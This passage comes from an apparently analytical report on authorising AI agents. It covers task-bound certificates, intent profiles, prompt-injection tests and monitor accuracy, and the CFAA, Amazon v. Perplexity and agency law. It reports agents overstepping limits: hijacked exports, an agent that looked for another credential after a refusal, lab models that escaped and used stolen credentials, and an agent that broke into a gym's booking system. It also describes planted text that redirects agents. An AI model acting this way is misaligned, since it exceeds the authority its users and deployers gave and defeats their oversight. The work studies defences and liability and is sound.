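Because both conditions must hold, a certificate can only reduce the agent's authority. Even a classifier controlled by an attacker could not give the agent a tool that the company had withheld. But the certificate could remove too little authority. If it wrongly included exports, the agent would be as free to export as before. Keeping the agent to what the manager asked therefore depends on an accurate certificate and accurate estimates of what each tool will do.

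Applied to the invoice request, the rules give results like these:

| Proposed action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices past their due date | Carry out | The request calls for it and the risk is low |
| Export the customer list | Refuse | The manager did not ask for an export |
| Write off a very old invoice | Refuse | The manager did not ask for any changes |
| Read every invoice from the last five years | Refuse or clarify | Reading is allowed, but not of so many records |
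| Read a late payer's letters | Refuse or clarify | They might explain the delay, but they are not invoices |
| Email the summary to the sales team | Refuse or clarify | The manager did not say who else should see it |

The letters are the hardest case. A good human assistant might open them, find that the customer disputes the invoice, and say so in the summary. But an agent with that much freedom could justify opening almost any correspondence. Zhu and Wang's approach is to ask the user when in doubt, which is safe but makes the agent less useful.

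When a request has several steps, the agent gets a separate certificate for each. If the manager wants to see the overdue invoices and then send reminders to some of the customers, the agent gets one certificate for reading the invoices and another for sending the reminders. The gateway issues the second only after the manager has chosen the customers.

### How well the certificates worked

Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway on 176 synthetic tasks, using certificates they had written themselves. Of these tasks, 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. The system left a dangerous tool visible or accepted an improper action in all 74 without certificates, and in none with them. The certificates therefore reduced what the agent could see and attempt, but no unsafe action was completed even without them, because the underlying software already held risky changes for review.

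An agent can misuse a tool it still has, for example by entering too large an amount, so hiding unneeded tools is not enough. In a trial with three open-weight models and 54 attack tasks, the models proposed unsafe calls in 50% to 93% of cases when they could see every tool. With the unneeded tools hidden, they still did so in 44% to 70% of cases. The check on each call then rejected all of these proposals.

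The results were much worse when the models had to write the certificates. Given 55 requests, they identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right records only 18% to 58% of the time. For the invoice request, a model would probably get "summarise" right but could easily get "overdue" wrong.

In the full test, the same models wrote the certificates and chose the actions. Zhu and Wang ran 34 tasks three times with each model, for a total of 306 trials. In the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gateway accepted 40 improper actions as drafts for a human to review and carried out none of them. In 24 of the 40, the agent asked for a larger amount than the user had requested, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led to a draft that looked like an ordinary new record.

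The absence of unsafe actions is less reassuring because the system also completed none of the 108 legitimate trials without review. It turned 36 into drafts, and another 67 failed because the agent's calls were malformed. The legitimate tasks Zhu and Wang name all involve changing or exporting records, so read-only requests might go better. Newer models would probably make fewer malformed calls. Zhu and Wang did not run the same models without certificates, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the certificates and how much from the review of drafts.

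They then rescored the trials under stricter limits, which reduced the improper drafts from 40 to none but also reduced the legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. They devised these limits after looking at the failures, so the limits may work less well on new tasks.

### A profile made from the deployer's policies

The Microsoft design in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's request as possibly mistaken or hostile and checks it against a profile of what the agent is for.

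The profile draws on three sources: organisational intent (the company's policies), role intent (the duties and limits of the agent's job) and developer intent (expressed in the agent's instructions, tools and workflows). If they conflict, organisational intent outranks role intent, which outranks developer intent. A lower source can fill gaps in a higher one but cannot permit what it forbids. All three may come from the deployer, because the "developer" here can be an employee who configured an agent that another company built.

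A language model turns these sources into a profile once for each agent. The profile lists the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, the tools and data it may use, and what it must not do. When a request arrives, another model compares it with the profile and puts it in one of four classes:

- malicious, if it has an explicit aim of attacking the system
- abusive, if it is a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something else
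- out of scope, if it is an honest request that does not belong to the agent's job
- benign, if it fits the profile

The system can then block the request or rewrite it into a permitted form, and it can check the agent's actions afterwards. A malicious request does not count as a departure from the profile if the agent refuses it.

"Summarise overdue invoices" is a benign request when a manager sends it to the finance agent. The same request is out of scope for the company's travel-booking agent, even if that agent's credentials give it access to the invoices. If the finance agent's profile includes chasing debts, it could also reasonably read a late payer's letters. A good profile can therefore settle some of the doubtful cases in the table, but it cannot determine who should receive this summary.

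The difference between "abusive" and "out of scope" is whether the user meant to repurpose the agent. The model has to judge that from the conversation, so this design attributes intent to the user rather than the agent.

### How well the profiles worked

To test the classification, Copty and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 interactions for 35 made-up agents, with the correct class of each fixed in advance. After automated checks, 887 remained. The researchers reviewed 100 of them by hand and agreed with 98 of the labels.

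They scored each class with F1, a measure that falls if a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. The average over the four classes was 43% for a model given only the interaction, 45% for one also given the company's policies and the agent's configuration, and 79% for one given the interaction and the profile. For out-of-scope requests, the profile raised the score from 8% to 76%. This is surprising because everything in the profile was already in the policies and configuration. So organising the information helps, though the benchmark may exaggerate the effect because its labels were built from similar lists of purposes and permitted actions.

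A second experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work and encounter text planted to hijack them. AgentDojo records whether each attack succeeded, so no model has to judge. Over 10,536 runs, Copty and colleagues compared their profile-based monitor with AlignmentCheck, which treats the user's request as the authorised aim. This is nearly a direct comparison of the two sources of purpose. The profile-based monitor ranked a successful attack above another run 94.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for AlignmentCheck.

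At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, however, 95.9% of the runs AlignmentCheck flagged were successful attacks, compared with 75.9% for the profile-based monitor. These figures imply that the profile-based monitor wrongly flagged about 9% of the runs without a successful attack, and AlignmentCheck about 1%. If attackers hijacked one run in a thousand, a company with 10,000 runs would catch about nine of the ten hijackings with the profile-based monitor and get about 900 false alarms. A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. The false-alarm rate in everyday work could also be quite different, because only 97 of the runs contained no attack.

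AgentDojo assumes that users are honest, so it could not test the profile's main advantage, which is catching users who are not.

A third experiment used the profile to rewrite or block requests before the simulated agent saw them. The agent was supposed to refuse everything except benign requests. Averaged over the four classes, it responded correctly 85% of the time, compared with 78% with DataFilter, an existing filter, and 69% without protection. It still fulfilled about a third of the malicious requests at least partly, and the share of benign requests it completed fell from 97% to 91%. In an ordinary office, where nearly all requests are legitimate, users would notice that drop far more than the gain in security.

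### Whose purpose counts

The certificate and the profile catch different kinds of misuse. The certificate represents the user's purpose, within limits the company has already set. The profile represents the deployer's purpose and whatever the developer built into the agent.

Suppose planted text in an invoice leads the finance agent to export the invoices to the company's accounting system. The agent does this every month, so a monitor that relied on its profile might allow the export. The certificate would stop it because the manager asked only for a summary.

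Suppose a clerk who is about to join a competitor asks the agent to export the customer list. The certificate would include the export because the clerk asked for it. The gateway would hold it for review as a high-risk action, but the reviewer would see an action that matched the request. A profile that allowed exports only to the accounting system would rule out this export from the start.

Privacy law is closer to the profile approach, because the controller sets the purpose of processing and an employee cannot create a lawful purpose by asking for something. But a profile covers everything the agent is meant to do, far more than any one task requires. A company could use both, allowing an action only if it fits the profile and the current request. Zhu and Wang's gateway could support this, because it already combines certificates with the company's standing policies. Using both would reduce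 misuse but would probably also block more legitimate work than either check alone.

### Recording what a person authorised

A service that receives a request from an agent also has to know who is behind the request. Darinor (2026) points out in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* that when an agent uses an employee's token, every system it contacts records the employee as the one who acted. If planted text makes the agent export a customer list at two in the morning, the log will show the employee running a legitimate export.

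Under OAuth token exchange, a standard published in 2020, a token can name both the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it. If the issuer signs the token, the service can verify where it came from and that nobody has altered it. According to Darinor, most systems that run agents still don't do this.

Such a token records who delegated to whom, but not necessarily for what task. A token naming the manager and the finance agent would look the same whether she had asked for a summary or an export, unless the issuer added limits. Banerjee recommends including the task in the credential, a certificate that expires within minutes.

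The limits can also be lost when one agent calls another. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the software vendor Permit.io, explains that if the second agent then calls a service, the service often receives only that agent's credential and not the original user's restrictions. For example, the finance agent might pass the overdue invoices to a separate writing agent whose own credential allows it to send email. To keep the manager's limits in force, each system in the chain would have to forward and check them.

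A payment mandate applies the same idea to spending. It is a signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy, such as a train ticket that costs up to 200 euros and is bought before Friday. The user states the limits, whereas Zhu and Wang's classifier has to infer them from a sentence. The signature is evidence that the user approved those limits, but not that the user would have wanted every purchase within them.

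A mandate also covers only payments. The man in Yao's example, whose agent committed him to an expensive sponsorship at Davos, could have signed a mandate for at most 1,000 Swiss francs. That would have stopped the agent from paying, but not from agreeing to the sponsorship in an email.

Standards bodies are still at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project would demonstrate how existing identity standards, including OAuth, could apply to agents inside companies, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for advice on how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and on how an agent "might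 convey the intent of its actions".

An agent that has followed planted instructions may report the wrong purpose without trying to deceive anyone. Zhu and Wang, Copty and colleagues, and Sinha and Zaharia all avoid relying on the running agent's own statement of purpose.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk, reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses and still describes the project as a planned one. NIST had also issued a separate request for information about securing AI agents. In response, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warned that agents need finer-grained access decisions than the systems organisations have deployed can provide. Two industry coalitions, also commenting to NIST, asked for records that clearly separate human intent from what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better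 Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST blog series on the subject.

Companies do not have to wait for new standards to narrow their tokens, since NIST says tightly scoped tokens, valid only for a particular service, are possible today. NIST also says moving to modern systems doesn't automatically remove overly broad access.

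### Vague tasks and ways around the gateway

Checking an agent's actions against its task works only if the task is definite enough. "Summarise overdue invoices" is fairly definite, though it leaves unclear whether the manager wants disputed invoices included. "Sort out our late payers" could cover reminders, discounts, payment plans or legal threats. A narrow certificate for that request would make the agent ask questions at every step, while a broad one would permit nearly anything. The manager may not have decided what she wants, and then even a perfect classifier would find no clear purpose in her request.

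Frequent questions and refusals can also weaken the check. Someone who has to approve 40 drafts a day will probably stop reading them before approving. An administrator who gets complaints about refused work may widen the profile until the complaints stop. Zhu and Wang list exhausted reviewers among the threats to their design, but neither they nor Copty and colleagues tested their systems with people doing real work over time.

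The checks also depend on the gateway controlling all the agent's access to data and tools, which Zhu and Wang assume. Their gateway would have refused the deletion at PocketOS if the staging task were read strictly. But if the agent could have used the token it found to reach Railway without going through the gateway, requiring a certificate there would not have prevented the deletion. A company therefore has to keep usable credentials out of the agent's reach, or have the service receiving the request require proof of the task as well as a token.

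Checking one action at a time can miss harm caused by a combination of actions, such as the retailer's ledger error. Banerjee proposes comparing the whole sequence of actions with what is normal for the task. The comparison is difficult when an agent can do the same job in many ways, as it is for the database systems that flag unusual queries.

### Data after release

A check on what the finance agent may read doesn't limit what it does afterwards with the customers' names, debts and perhaps bank details in the invoices. The agent might put more of these in the summary than the manager needs, or store them in its memory and use them in another task. Sinha and Zaharia concede that their policy controls which actions run, "not what flows through the allowed ones". In their example, planted text could have asked the agent to include customers' details in the dashboard post. The agent would still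 have been using the right tool, so only the person approving the post could have noticed.

Zhu and Wang likewise say that a certificate does not prove that every later use of the data serves a proper purpose. They suggest combining it with information-flow control, which attaches restrictions to data and enforces them wherever the data goes. That could stop the agent from copying bank details into an email, but it is harder to apply to a summary, because the agent rewrites the information. A sentence such as "three customers in Leeds are close to bankruptcy" may reveal a great deal without copying any field.

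The safest course is to release less data. The gateway could give the agent customer names, amounts and due dates but leave out the bank details, much as older privacy databases rewrote queries to leave out diagnoses.

### Fit with a task and the agent's own intention

None of these systems establishes what the agent was trying to do. Zhu and Wang write that a certificate does not even prove the user's mental intent, since it is only a bounded interpretation of the request. A critic could therefore argue that "intent-based" access control is misnamed and does not address the real danger.

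The complaint about the name is fair. Whether the danger remains depends on the harm. Suppose three agents each try to export the customer list after a manager asks for a summary. One has followed instructions planted in text it read, one has misunderstood the request, and one is pursuing an aim of its own. The gateway refuses all three exports. The company would like to know which agent it has, but it doesn't need to know before refusing, and a check that first had to work out why the agent tried to export the list would be slower and more often wrong.

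The agent's intention matters more for actions that do fit the task. Suppose the agent reads the overdue invoices, which it is allowed to do, and leaves one customer out of the summary. The omission would pass the same checks whether it was accidental or deliberate. The difference affects what the agent will do next, since an agent that is protecting a customer should keep omitting that customer however the manager words the request, while accidental omissions should fall on different customers. Distinguishing the two requires repeated runs under varied conditions, like the tests that Ward and colleagues designed, and no gateway does this when it decides whether to allow a single action.

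An agent's reaction to being refused permission can also provide some evidence of its intent. One agent might accept the refusal and finish the summary, while another might look for a different credential, as the PocketOS agent did. Neither reaction proves an intention, but a company that logs what its agent does after each refusal will learn more about it than one that only counts blocked actions.

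## Who accesses a computer when an AI agent does it

An agent that looks for another credential after being refused access may enter someone else's system, and someone may then have broken the criminal law as well as a company's rules. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986 and punishes "whoever" accesses a computer in certain ways. With an AI agent, a user may have set the task, a developer's servers may have generated the steps, and software may have carried them out. Courts then have to decide which person or company accessed the computer.

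### Intentional access without authorisation

The CFAA's most widely used offence, in section 1030(a)(2), applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and so obtains information. It covers "protected" computers, which include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, as SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains. Nearly everything connected to the internet therefore qualifies. Victims can also sue under the same wording, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

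Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986. The Senate committee responsible wanted to exclude people who got into a computer by mistake or through carelessness.

The Supreme Court took up the other element, authorisation, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department's policy forbade searches for private purposes. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Wu quotes the test in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, under which a person "either can or cannot" enter a system or an area within it. A bad purpose does not make permitted access unauthorised. The Court warned that the statute would otherwise criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer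 that an employer reserves for business.

Privacy law, by contrast, can depend on why someone opened a record. A claims handler who opens a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity breaks the purpose limit on that data, but under *Van Buren* she commits no hacking offence if her login covers the record. The same applies to an insurer's AI agent that reads a full medical history to answer a billing query. If the agent instead got into a file that the insurer had closed to it, a good purpose, such as deciding a claim more accurately, would not make the access authorised.

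The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too, which matters for task-bound authorisation. If a gateway blocks an agent from opening a file because it does not fit the task, the gate is down in the technical sense. If the limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, it looks more like the police department's policy.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

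*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a federal appeals court has applied the CFAA to an AI agent. Perplexity AI makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out who communicates with whom when a customer asks the Assistant to buy something:

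1. The customer's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction on the page, and the customer's browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow such agents in its store. Browsers normally send websites a short "user-agent string" that identifies the software, but Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the Assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October and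 sued in November. Amazon said that trespass using code was no less unlawful than trespass using a lockpick, and Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which users had let a rival social network use their Facebook accounts and Facebook had told it to stop. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the rival needed permission from both the users and Facebook. By the same reasoning, a shopper's consent could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction a week later, before it took effect.

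### The ruling of 4 August 2026

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit then set the injunction aside. It held that Perplexity had not itself accessed Amazon's computers, because *Van Buren* describes access as entering a system or a part of one, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed without discussion who had accessed the computers in that case. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation.

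The panel also found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as its tool. It held that the user accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant". The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because "whoever" in the statute means a person, which includes a company but not software. The panel wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

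The judges supported this with the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges did not believe that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser.

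The panel's reasoning on Amazon's second claim is less convincing. California's computer crime law also covers "causing to be accessed", and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers choose the Assistant's next step, so they arguably cause input to Amazon's computers. The panel accepted that the California definition may be broader, but still focused on the person doing or causing the access, and concluded that this person was the user.

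Perplexity also argued that any intent to enter the password-protected parts of the site belonged to the user. The panel did not need to decide this. The argument is persuasive about the user, since someone who asks an agent to buy toilet paper wants it to reach the checkout. It is a weaker defence for Perplexity, because two parties can intend the same entry. Perplexity knew that its customers would send the Assistant into their Amazon accounts, and according to the complaint it reworked its software so that they still could. If the panel had decided the case on intent rather than access, Perplexity would probably have had more difficulty defending itself.

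### What remains open

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The panel expressly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity's control of the Assistant might mean that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. It also left tort claims open and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

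Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents entering their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September. The case is back before the district court, and Amazon has since amended its complaint, so the claims there may differ from those the panel considered. Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026) gives the chronology.

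### Arguments about the ruling

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief for Perplexity, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct because users operate the tool (EFF). McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the district court's order "a shockingly poor effort" and thinks the panel replaced a bad precedent with a better one. He praises the panel for recognising that the agent acted on users' instructions.

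Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. The comparison understates Perplexity's role, because autofill inserts details that the customer has stored, whereas Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the site. The judges also challenged the browser comparison at the hearing in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, later complained that the panel had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control, and said the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)).

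Eric Goldman, a law professor, shares some of that worry. In comments published with McCarthy's post, he expects courts to examine closely what each provider does for its users, with liability depending on an "undefined and currently invisible line". He also asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon may be able to sue them.

Wu agrees with the result but expects the reasoning to become outdated quickly. Many agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, now run on their provider's computers instead of in the user's browser. A shopper could make the same request with the same intent, but the provider's computer would then contact Amazon. Wu would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. Courts would presume that a provider shares its user's authorisation while the agent carries out the user's task, and Amazon would have to show that a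 particular access served the provider's own purposes.

This is a better guide than a server's location to what the user and provider were each trying to do. But it brings back purpose, which *Van Buren* had largely excluded. The difficult cases would be those with two purposes. Suppose the agent buys the toilet paper for the user and, during the same visit to the same pages, records Amazon's prices for the provider's own research. Wu says a platform can look for evidence of purpose in the requests that reach its servers and get the rest through litigation. That might reveal a provider collecting prices from pages no customer asked about, but probably not a second use of pages the agent had to open anyway.

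Wu also argues that Amazon's technical block was not a gate in *Van Buren*'s sense, because it targeted the customer's choice of software while her password remained valid. Similarly, the Ninth Circuit held in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) that taking data by a forbidden method does not violate California's law if the taking itself is generally permitted. But a barrier that stops Comet and admits Safari is still a technical barrier, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether it matters under *Van Buren* that the barrier depends on the visitor's software.

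### The laboratory incidents

In the Perplexity case, a customer wanted the agent to enter the site, and the parties disagreed about whether it was allowed to. During tests in the summer of 2026, AI laboratories' models entered systems they plainly had no permission to enter, and it is hard to identify anyone who wanted them to.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in an environment with a single link to the outside. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, recount that the models got out on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face two days later, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. They used stolen credentials to get information they needed for their task, according to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three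 organisations' systems during security tests. Its staff had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. (Anthropic later concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.)

Lack of authorisation is easy to show here, since the victims had not let the models in. Access would also be easier to prove than in the Perplexity case, because the laboratories were running their own models with no customer in between. If a model is a tool, the laboratory is the obvious candidate for its user.

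The prosecution would have difficulty proving that the defendant acted "intentionally". A model may have aimed to get into Hugging Face, but a model is not a "whoever" under the statute. A company is one, but its intent would have to come from people in it. The engineers intended to run security tests, and Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that the models broke into real systems while trying to complete them. By Duff's test, the engineers did not aim at the break-ins, because they would not have considered the tests a failure if the models had stayed inside the test environment. If they expected that environment to contain the models, they did not have oblique intent either, since that requires virtual certainty that the break-ins would happen.

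The engineers meant the models to attack test systems, which they were allowed to do. A prosecutor might argue that the engineers still intended hacking and that only the target was different, but they had no unlawful intention that a court could carry over from the planned target to the real one.

Cohen and colleagues see a way around this problem in the CFAA's provisions on damage, one of which mentions recklessness. Each provision combines a requirement about conduct with one about the result:

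| Provision | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access | Obtaining information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intentionally causing damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Recklessly causing damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Causing damage and loss, even by accident |

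They argue that a company could be reckless under (a)(5)(B) if it switches off safeguards and gives a capable hacking model a route to the internet. But that provision requires intentional access and applies recklessness only to the damage, so recklessness about whether a model will escape does not meet the access requirement.

Tucker quotes a security executive who compares the laboratories to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The comparison is a good argument for making the laboratories pay, but it is about carelessness, and the CFAA has no offence of carelessly letting a program into someone else's computer.

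The best precedent for a prosecutor is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and caused far more disruption than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but did not have to prove he intended the damage. So a person can be guilty of unauthorised access through a program that runs without further direction. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers. According to published accounts, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic chose to send a model into the systems it entered. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives this as one reason why most commentators think a CFAA violation is unlikely.

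The answer could change if someone at a laboratory knew what was happening. Suppose an engineer saw that a model was inside another company's network and let it continue to see what it would do. The first entry would still have been an accident, but the engineer would have chosen the continued access. Similarly, someone who reran the test after several escapes without fixing the environment could not plausibly claim to have expected it to contain the model. When staff learned of an escape may therefore matter more than anything about the model.

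### When a user's agent breaks in

The gap also arises outside laboratories. A man in Australia asked his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking system and removed somebody else, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). If an American court applied the Ninth Circuit's formula, the man would have accessed the system with the agent's help, even though he asked only for a place in the class and may never have considered a break-in.

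In the Perplexity case, the user's request covered the entry into Amazon, so treating the user as the one who accessed the site matched what the user wanted. In the fitness case, the agent chose to break in as a way to do its task. Evidence that the man intended the break-in could include his telling the agent to do whatever it took, or watching it probe the system and letting it continue. If he did neither, there may have been an unauthorised entry that no person intended.

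In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. In June, before the laboratory incidents, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot change what prosecutors must prove. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in mid-October that nobody had filed criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents. It also reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the statute to "AI agent operators". Naming operators would settle who can be liable, but it would do little about the laboratory cases unless Congress also accepted a lower level of culpability than intent for the access itself.

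### The British statute

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own during an evaluation on 4 August. The main British hacking law is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The intent need not concern any particular computer, program or data.

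British law describes the conduct more broadly than the CFAA does. Perplexity's servers cause a customer's computer to perform a function whenever they send the Assistant an instruction, regardless of whose browser then contacts Amazon. A British court would probably turn quickly to whether someone entitled to control access had consented. If it decided that Amazon's consent was necessary, the cease-and-desist letter would be strong evidence that Perplexity knew it lacked that consent.

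The British Act is at least as hard to apply to the laboratories as the American one. A tester who believes that a model is sealed off does not intend it to reach an outside system and does not know that it is doing so without permission. Under section 3, which covers impairing computers, recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

The British case *DPP v Bignell* (1997) had facts close to those of *Van Buren*. Two police officers had a computer operator look up details of cars for private reasons, and the High Court found no offence under section 1. Two years later, the House of Lords criticised the High Court's reasoning but thought the result was probably right, because the officers had only asked the operator, who accessed the computer himself and had authority to answer such requests. If the officers had asked an AI agent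 instead, there would have been no operator to whom the access could be attributed. The officers themselves would have caused the computer to perform the search, and the case would have depended on whether their own authority covered it.

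## When an AI agent's acts count as its principal's

A prosecutor has to find a person with a culpable state of mind, and in the laboratory break-ins there may have been no such person. This problem seldom arises with contracts, because courts decide whether a company made a promise by asking what the other side could reasonably understand. A company can therefore owe money under an agreement that none of its employees has read.

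### Objective assent

In 1952, after drinking with a man named Lucy, a Virginia restaurant owner named Zehmer wrote on the back of a bill that he would sell Lucy his farm for $50,000. Zehmer later said he was joking, but in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court made him sell. As Gervais and Nay explain, the judges looked at what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to Lucy, whatever he privately meant, a standard lawyers call objective assent.

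Judges applied the same idea to machines long before AI agents existed. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on two English cases. In one, the owner of a ticket machine made an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepted by paying. In the other, insurers had to honour policies that software issued automatically under criteria they had set, even if they did not yet know a policy existed.

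Gervais and Nay conclude that the decision to deploy a system for transactions supplies the intent that contract law requires. This explains why a contract exists, but it uses "intent" loosely. A manager who switches on a purchasing agent intends to buy things in general, but may never have considered the particular purchase it makes. It is more accurate to say that she accepts the risk of the agent's deals.

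### Statutes on electronic agents

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person's review, which easily covers today's AI agents. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent even if no person was aware of what the agents did or of the resulting terms. The official commentary calls the electronic agent a tool and makes whoever uses it responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition.

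The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Other law determines when an action is attributable.

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting that lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. To apply this exception, a court need only consider what the people on each side expected and knew.

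### Authority and the scope of work

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. A legal agent has actual authority for an act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. They have apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised because of something the principal did, such as giving the agent a job title. A sales manager whose employer has privately forbidden discounts has no actual authority to offer one, but a customer who does not know about the ban can usually hold the employer to it.

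Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his round, his employer is liable. The employer generally would not be liable if the driver had taken the van to move his own furniture, because that trip did not serve the employer's purposes.

These rules do not apply directly to software. A legal agent has to consent to act for the principal, and both must be persons who can hold rights and owe duties. The Restatement's commentary therefore treats computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user faces the same legal consequences as with any other tool.

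*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, adds practical reasons not to treat an AI agent as a legal agent. An AI agent cannot hold property or forfeit a licence, and it has no income or reputation to protect, so liability cannot deter it from disloyalty the way it deters people. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Such a company could be a legal agent, although anyone who sued it might recover very little.

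The view of software as a tool protects outsiders well but can be hard on users, because a tool has no limits to its authority. Using agency law as an analogy brings some limits back, but not every rule transfers equally well:

| Rule | What a court asks about a human | Difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Did the legal agent reasonably believe that the principal wanted this? | The agent may have no beliefs, or none that a court can establish |
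| Apparent authority | Did the principal's conduct lead an outsider to believe that the legal agent was authorised? | Very little, since the test concerns only the principal and the outsider |
| Employer's liability | Did the employee commit a wrong while doing assigned work or serving the employer? | Software owes no legal duties, and its purpose may be disputed |

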